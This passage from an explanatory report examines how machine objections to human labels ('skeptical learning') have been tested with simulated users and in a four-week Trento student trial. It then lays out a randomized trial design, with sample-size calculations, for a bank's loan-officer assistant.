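Published accounts of the Chinese tools explain their workings much better than their effects on rulings. It is hard to find solid measurements of how often a warning changes a ruling, or of whether sentences for similar crimes have become more alike. Official reports describe intended benefits, and the Cologne article's evidence on pressure consists of rules and judges' comments, so neither establishes how large the effect is.

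The Leiden thesis *Smart courts, smart justice?* suggests one reason supporters may not have waited for such evidence. It attributes the reform mainly to a belief that automation will turn the administration of justice into a real science, and that this will make rulings fairer and more efficient. The thesis also argues that the reform has contradictory goals.

Because courts try out the details locally, researchers could compare courts that introduce warnings early with similar courts that introduce them later. They would need the first drafts as well as the final rulings, and they would need independent judges to read both versions of a sample of changed rulings without knowing which came first. A narrower range of sentences would show that judges were sentencing more alike, but only the independent review could show whether the sentences that disappeared were mistakes or justified exceptions.

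A bank that compares its officers with each other can avoid some of these problems. The program can show a warning only to the officer at first, let her record her reason in the file, and give managers totals instead of individual warnings. The bank should also have someone review a random sample of decisions that match the usual pattern, because the program will never flag an officer's rejection of an unusual but creditworthy applicant if her colleagues would have rejected the applicant too.

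## Testing the system with simulated and real users

Most of the evidence on skeptical learning and on switching control comes from simulated users, short programs that stand in for the person. A simulated user typically looks up the correct label, replaces it with a wrong one at a set rate, and follows a fixed rule for answering objections. Mazzoni and Failla, who tested iRAG this way, note that earlier studies of skeptical learning and learning to defer also used simulated users. Studies with real users are rare because, according to Bontempelli, they take a lot of time and money and need specialists from several disciplines.

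### What simulated users can and can't show

A simulation can show whether a mechanism works when people behave as the builder assumes. The builder can run the same 2,000 loan applications through the program with and without objections. The objections must have caused any difference in the results, because nothing else changed. The builder also knows every correct answer and can try conditions that no bank would accept, such as an officer who gets 40% of applications wrong.

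Simulations also make it easy to change one assumption and check whether the conclusion still holds. In 2020, for example, Bontempelli and colleagues got much the same results whether the simulated user always corrected a mistake when challenged or sometimes repeated it.

A failure in simulation is a useful warning. The experiments with Frank showed that accepting every suggestion could ruin a perfect expert's decisions, and it was better to learn that from a program than from real applicants. A success is weaker evidence, because the rule for answering objections may almost guarantee it:

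| Study | How the simulated user answered an objection | Could an objection spoil a right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Always gave the correct label | No |
| Bontempelli and colleagues, 2020 | Sometimes repeated a mistake, but always kept a right answer | No |
| iRAG | Accepted a suggestion only if a checking program judged it correct | Only if the checker was wrong |
| Frank | Accepted everything, declined everything or chose at random | Yes |

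In the first three studies, the program's objections could hardly do any harm, so these studies can't measure over-reliance. The 2020 study also assumed that an objection burdens the user about as much as a request for a label, although people may find being contradicted more unpleasant than being asked.

Simulated users don't get annoyed, get tired or give in to persuasion unless someone programs them to. *The Effects of Reluctant and Fallible Users in Interactive Online Machine Learning* (Tegen, Davidsson and Persson) notes that researchers often assume a user who always answers, and always correctly. Habibelahian, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) add that people learn about the data while they work with it, so the quality of their answers can change. Most systems ignore this, and the few that allow for mistakes may assume a small, fixed amount of error.

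A builder could program a simulated loan officer who starts to ignore objections in the third week, or who becomes stricter after a large employer closes. But the builder would have to guess when she loses patience and how much stricter she becomes, and the results would depend on those guesses. Such a simulation can show how irritated an officer could get before the program stops working well, but it can't predict how much the program will irritate real officers.

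Results also depend on which users are tested. *Personal Context Recognition from Sensors* (Zhang, 2022) describes early tests that drew on recorded data from 72 Trento students but included only the 42 who had mislabeled more than 20% of their readings, to highlight the method's potential. Objections raised the F1 score from 0.38 to 0.51 for this group, but a typical student would probably have gained less.

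### The four-week trial in Trento

Bontempelli and colleagues tested the redesigned program on students at the University of Trento who could answer its objections themselves. The students installed an app that collected sensor data from their phones, and the program trained a separate model for each student to predict where they were. The trial had three parts:

1. In the first week, the app asked every half hour where the student was. The program accepted every answer and trained the model on it.
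2. In the second and third weeks, the half-hourly questions continued. At 7 p.m. each day, the program also sent all its objections to that day's answers.
3. In the fourth week, the half-hourly questions stopped. At 7 p.m., the app listed the locations the model had predicted over the previous 24 hours and asked the student to mark the wrong ones.

The original design let the program skip questions when it was confident, but the researchers removed this feature because the sensor data didn't reach the model in time. The trial therefore didn't test whether the program could ask fewer questions while it was still learning.

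Students who answered at least 75% of the questions received €30, and three of the most active won €100 each. Even so, many dropped out or supplied little data. Of the 77 people who installed the app, 58 supplied sensor data and answers. The number sending sensor data fell from 48 in the first week to 37 in the last. All 42 who filled in a background questionnaire studied in the department of information engineering and computer science, and 90% were men.

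On most days, more than half of the objections went unanswered because the phone was offline or the student didn't reply within 12 hours. When students answered, they accepted the machine's label 25% of the time. In 80% of the remaining answers, they confirmed their first label.

By these percentages, students gave a third label, neither their own first answer nor the machine's, in 15% of replies (0.75 × 0.20), and changed their first answer in 40% of replies overall. An objection can therefore lead someone to correct a mistake even when the suggested label is also wrong. A loan officer who can only choose "approve" or "reject" has no third label to switch to.

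The researchers tested whether the objections improved the model by comparing it with a version that never objected. The two had almost identical F1 scores, so objecting brought no advantage on average. In the last week, students rated 76% of the predictions as correct.

The 76% result is encouraging for a program that might answer routine questions itself, but it doesn't measure the value of objections, because students didn't rate predictions from the version without them. It may also be too high, because students could save time by marking only some of the mistakes, and more than half of these evening lists went unanswered. Most of the students' earlier answers were "home", so a program that always predicted "home" might have scored well too. A bank would also need far fewer errors than one in four before it let a machine decide.

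### Why the objections made no difference

The low response rate could almost fully explain the result. If students answered 50 of every 100 objections, which is more than they did on most days, they would accept the machine's label about 12 times, give a third label about 8 times and confirm their first answer 30 times. If the first answer stood whenever an objection expired, only about 20 labels would change for every 100 objections. The two versions of the model therefore learned from nearly the same labels, and any difference in accuracy was likely to be small.

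Bontempelli and colleagues suggest several other explanations. One is that the students were already consistent, since the trial was short and asked a single, simple question. People usually know where they are, whereas a loan officer has to weigh conflicting evidence. The high share of confirmed answers fits this explanation, but students who were stubborn or remembered their first answer would have produced the same figure.

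Bontempelli's thesis goes further and attributes the result to attentive students who gave correct answers, but the trial doesn't establish that. The researchers chose location partly because they could calculate a student's true location from satellite positioning data, but their published comparison uses the students' own labels as the correct answers. A student who wrongly reported being at home, and confirmed it when challenged, would count as right both times.

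The choice of standard can even reverse a result. In simulations on the earlier students' data, Zhang found that objections made the model better at predicting where students really were but worse at predicting where they would say they were. That is unsurprising, because the simulated students replaced their own labels with the true ones when challenged. The Trento comparison could therefore have missed an improvement, or even counted it as a loss.

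Missing sensor data could plausibly also explain why students refused most of the model's objections. Some phones didn't support every sensor, and students could switch sensors off. A model with less data makes more mistakes, so more of its objections are false alarms. We therefore can't tell from the refusals alone whether the students were reliable or the model was poor. Comparing students with complete sensor data to those without it would help separate the two explanations.

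The students may also have rejected the machine's labels out of frustration, but the trial offers little evidence either way. Irritation at being contradicted is probably not the main reason they ignored evening lists, because they still ignored more than half of them in the last week, when the program no longer contradicted them. It could still have influenced the answers they did give.

The researchers planned a discussion with ten of the most active participants about how it felt to be challenged, but the thesis chapter on the trial reports no findings from it. The most active participants were the least likely to have been annoyed, so a bank that wants to know why people ignore its program should interview the ones who stopped answering.

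The way the questions were asked may also have affected the answers. A student who got an objection at 7 p.m. might have to remember where they had been that morning, so some of the changed labels could be memory errors instead of corrections. The app asked students where they had been only if they disagreed with the machine's label, so a tired student could save effort by agreeing. In a loan program, accepting and refusing a suggestion should take the same number of clicks.

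### Four types of user

An average can also hide large differences between people. Zeni and colleagues found that the 72 students in the earlier study behaved so differently that no single approach would suit them all. Zhang describes four common types, which the researchers identified by looking at each student's results:

| Type | How the student answered | Effect of objections in simulation |
|---|---|---|
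| Inattentive | Often wrong, with no clear pattern at first | The largest benefit |
| Predictable | Followed a clear pattern that often differed from the true location | A large benefit, but only after about 190 readings in the example |
| Reliable | Mostly right | Almost none, because the program rarely objected |
| Tricky | Claimed to be at home far more often than was true | None, because the program learned the false pattern |

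The inattentive student resembles a loan officer who knows her policy but sometimes slips, which is the case skeptical learning was designed for. The reliable student resembles a careful officer, for whom the program makes little difference. The flat average result could mean that most of the Trento students were reliable, or that objections helped some students and made others' labels worse.

The benefit for the predictable student is the least likely to carry over to real people, because the simulated student gave the true location as soon as the program objected. A real officer who consistently misreads a field on the application form would misread it again and confirm her decision. The objection would help only if it showed her what she had misunderstood.

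Location data could have exposed the tricky student, because it showed the student's "home" in too many different places. The researchers had withheld this data from the program so that they could use it to determine the correct answers. A real program could use such outside information, just as a bank's program could use repayment records.

### A test for a loan office

A bank can avoid most of the Trento trial's limitations by planning its measurements before the launch. It needs test files with known answers, which it can mix in with the officers' ordinary work after changing names and dates. Closed loans supply these for approved applicants. For rejected ones, three experienced officers who have never used the program can read each file separately, and the bank can treat the majority's label as correct. The test then has six steps:

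1. **Measure the starting point.** Every officer labels 200 test files before anyone uses the assistant.
2. **Form two groups at random.** One group gets objections. For the other, the program runs silently and stores the objections it would have raised. Both groups label the same 200 new test files.
3. **Record the first label.** Officers in both groups enter a decision before they see any advice.
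4. **Repeat some files.** Officers see a sample of the files again several weeks later, and the bank calculates raw agreement and kappa.
5. **Plant wrong suggestions.** On 40 additional test files, the program argues against the officer's first label whenever that label is correct, which shows how often she resists bad advice.
6. **Switch the assistant off.** After the trial, both groups label another set of test files without it.

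The planted suggestions affect no real applicants because they appear only on test files. The bank should tell officers in advance that the trial includes some wrong suggestions, without saying where. It should also keep these files out of the model's training data and out of the records behind the skepticism score. If 16 officers each label about 80% of their 40 files correctly at first, the bank gets about 500 tests of whether they resist a wrong suggestion.

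A third group would make the results easier to interpret. The program would prompt these officers to reread the disputed files but show them no label or reason. If they corrected as many mistakes as the officers who saw suggestions, the benefit would come from rereading, and the bank could get it without the risk of persuading officers to accept a wrong label.

The bank should also record how many objections officers answer, how long they take and what reasons they give. Each week, it should briefly ask them how they find the interruptions. The main comparison should include everyone assigned to each group, even those who stopped responding. Otherwise, the results will describe only the officers who liked the program enough to keep using it.

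#### How many officers the test needs

Suppose that officers label 80% of test files correctly without help, and the bank wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of 4 percentage points in either direction, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing a few officers on thousands of files isn't enough, because officers differ in skill and one group may happen to get the better ones. A bank that skips the first step and compares the groups only after the launch needs

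officers per group = 7.84 × 2 × (variance between officers + variance of one officer's score) / difference²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. If the officers' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points, the variance between officers is 0.05², or 0.0025. An officer's score on 100 files also varies by chance, with a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, or 0.0016. The bank therefore needs

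7.84 × 2 × (0.0025 + 0.0016) / 0.04² = 40.2

or 41 officers in each group. Giving each officer 1,000 files instead of 100 would reduce this only to 27, because extra files don't make the officers any more alike.

Having every officer label 200 files before the launch and 200 during the trial helps much more, because the bank can then compare each officer with herself, and the differences in skill cancel out. The change in one officer's score has a variance of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or 0.0016, so the bank needs only about 16 officers per group. This assumes that their skill would otherwise have stayed the same and that the program affects them all about equally. At three minutes a file, the 400 files take each officer 20 hours.

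A bank with only ten officers could reliably detect a change of about 8 points, but not one of 4 points. It could join with other banks, or accept that its trial will detect only large effects.

#### When consistency rises and accuracy falls

Suppose that the test files include 800 ordinary applicants and 200 self-employed ones, all of whom deserve a loan. The model has learned from officers who misread the form early on and rejected many of the self-employed. It now catches lapses on ordinary applications but objects when officers approve someone who is self-employed. The test might give these results:

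| | Without suggestions | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applicants labeled correctly | 688 of 800 (86%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
| Self-employed applicants labeled correctly | 112 of 200 (56%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| All applicants labeled correctly | 80% | 76% |
| Same label on a second reading | 71% | 79% |

The last row is calculated by assuming that an officer's mistakes on the two readings are independent. An officer who is right 86% of the time then gives the same label twice with a probability of 0.86² + 0.14², or 0.76. For self-employed applicants, this probability rises from 0.51 to 0.68 with the assistant, because officers using it are wrong 80% of the time and usually repeat the same wrong answer.

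The overall accuracy shows that the assistant did harm, and the separate rows show where. A bank that measured only repeated decisions would conclude that the assistant had worked. The bank should decide before the trial which kinds of applicant to examine separately, because if it looks at dozens of groups afterwards, some will seem worse off just by chance.

The follow-up with the assistant switched off shows whether the harm lasts. If officers go back to approving 56% of the self-employed applicants, they were giving way to the program's objections, and the bank can correct the stored labels and retrain the model. If they still approve only 20%, they have adopted the model's mistake, and the bank will have to retrain the officers as well.
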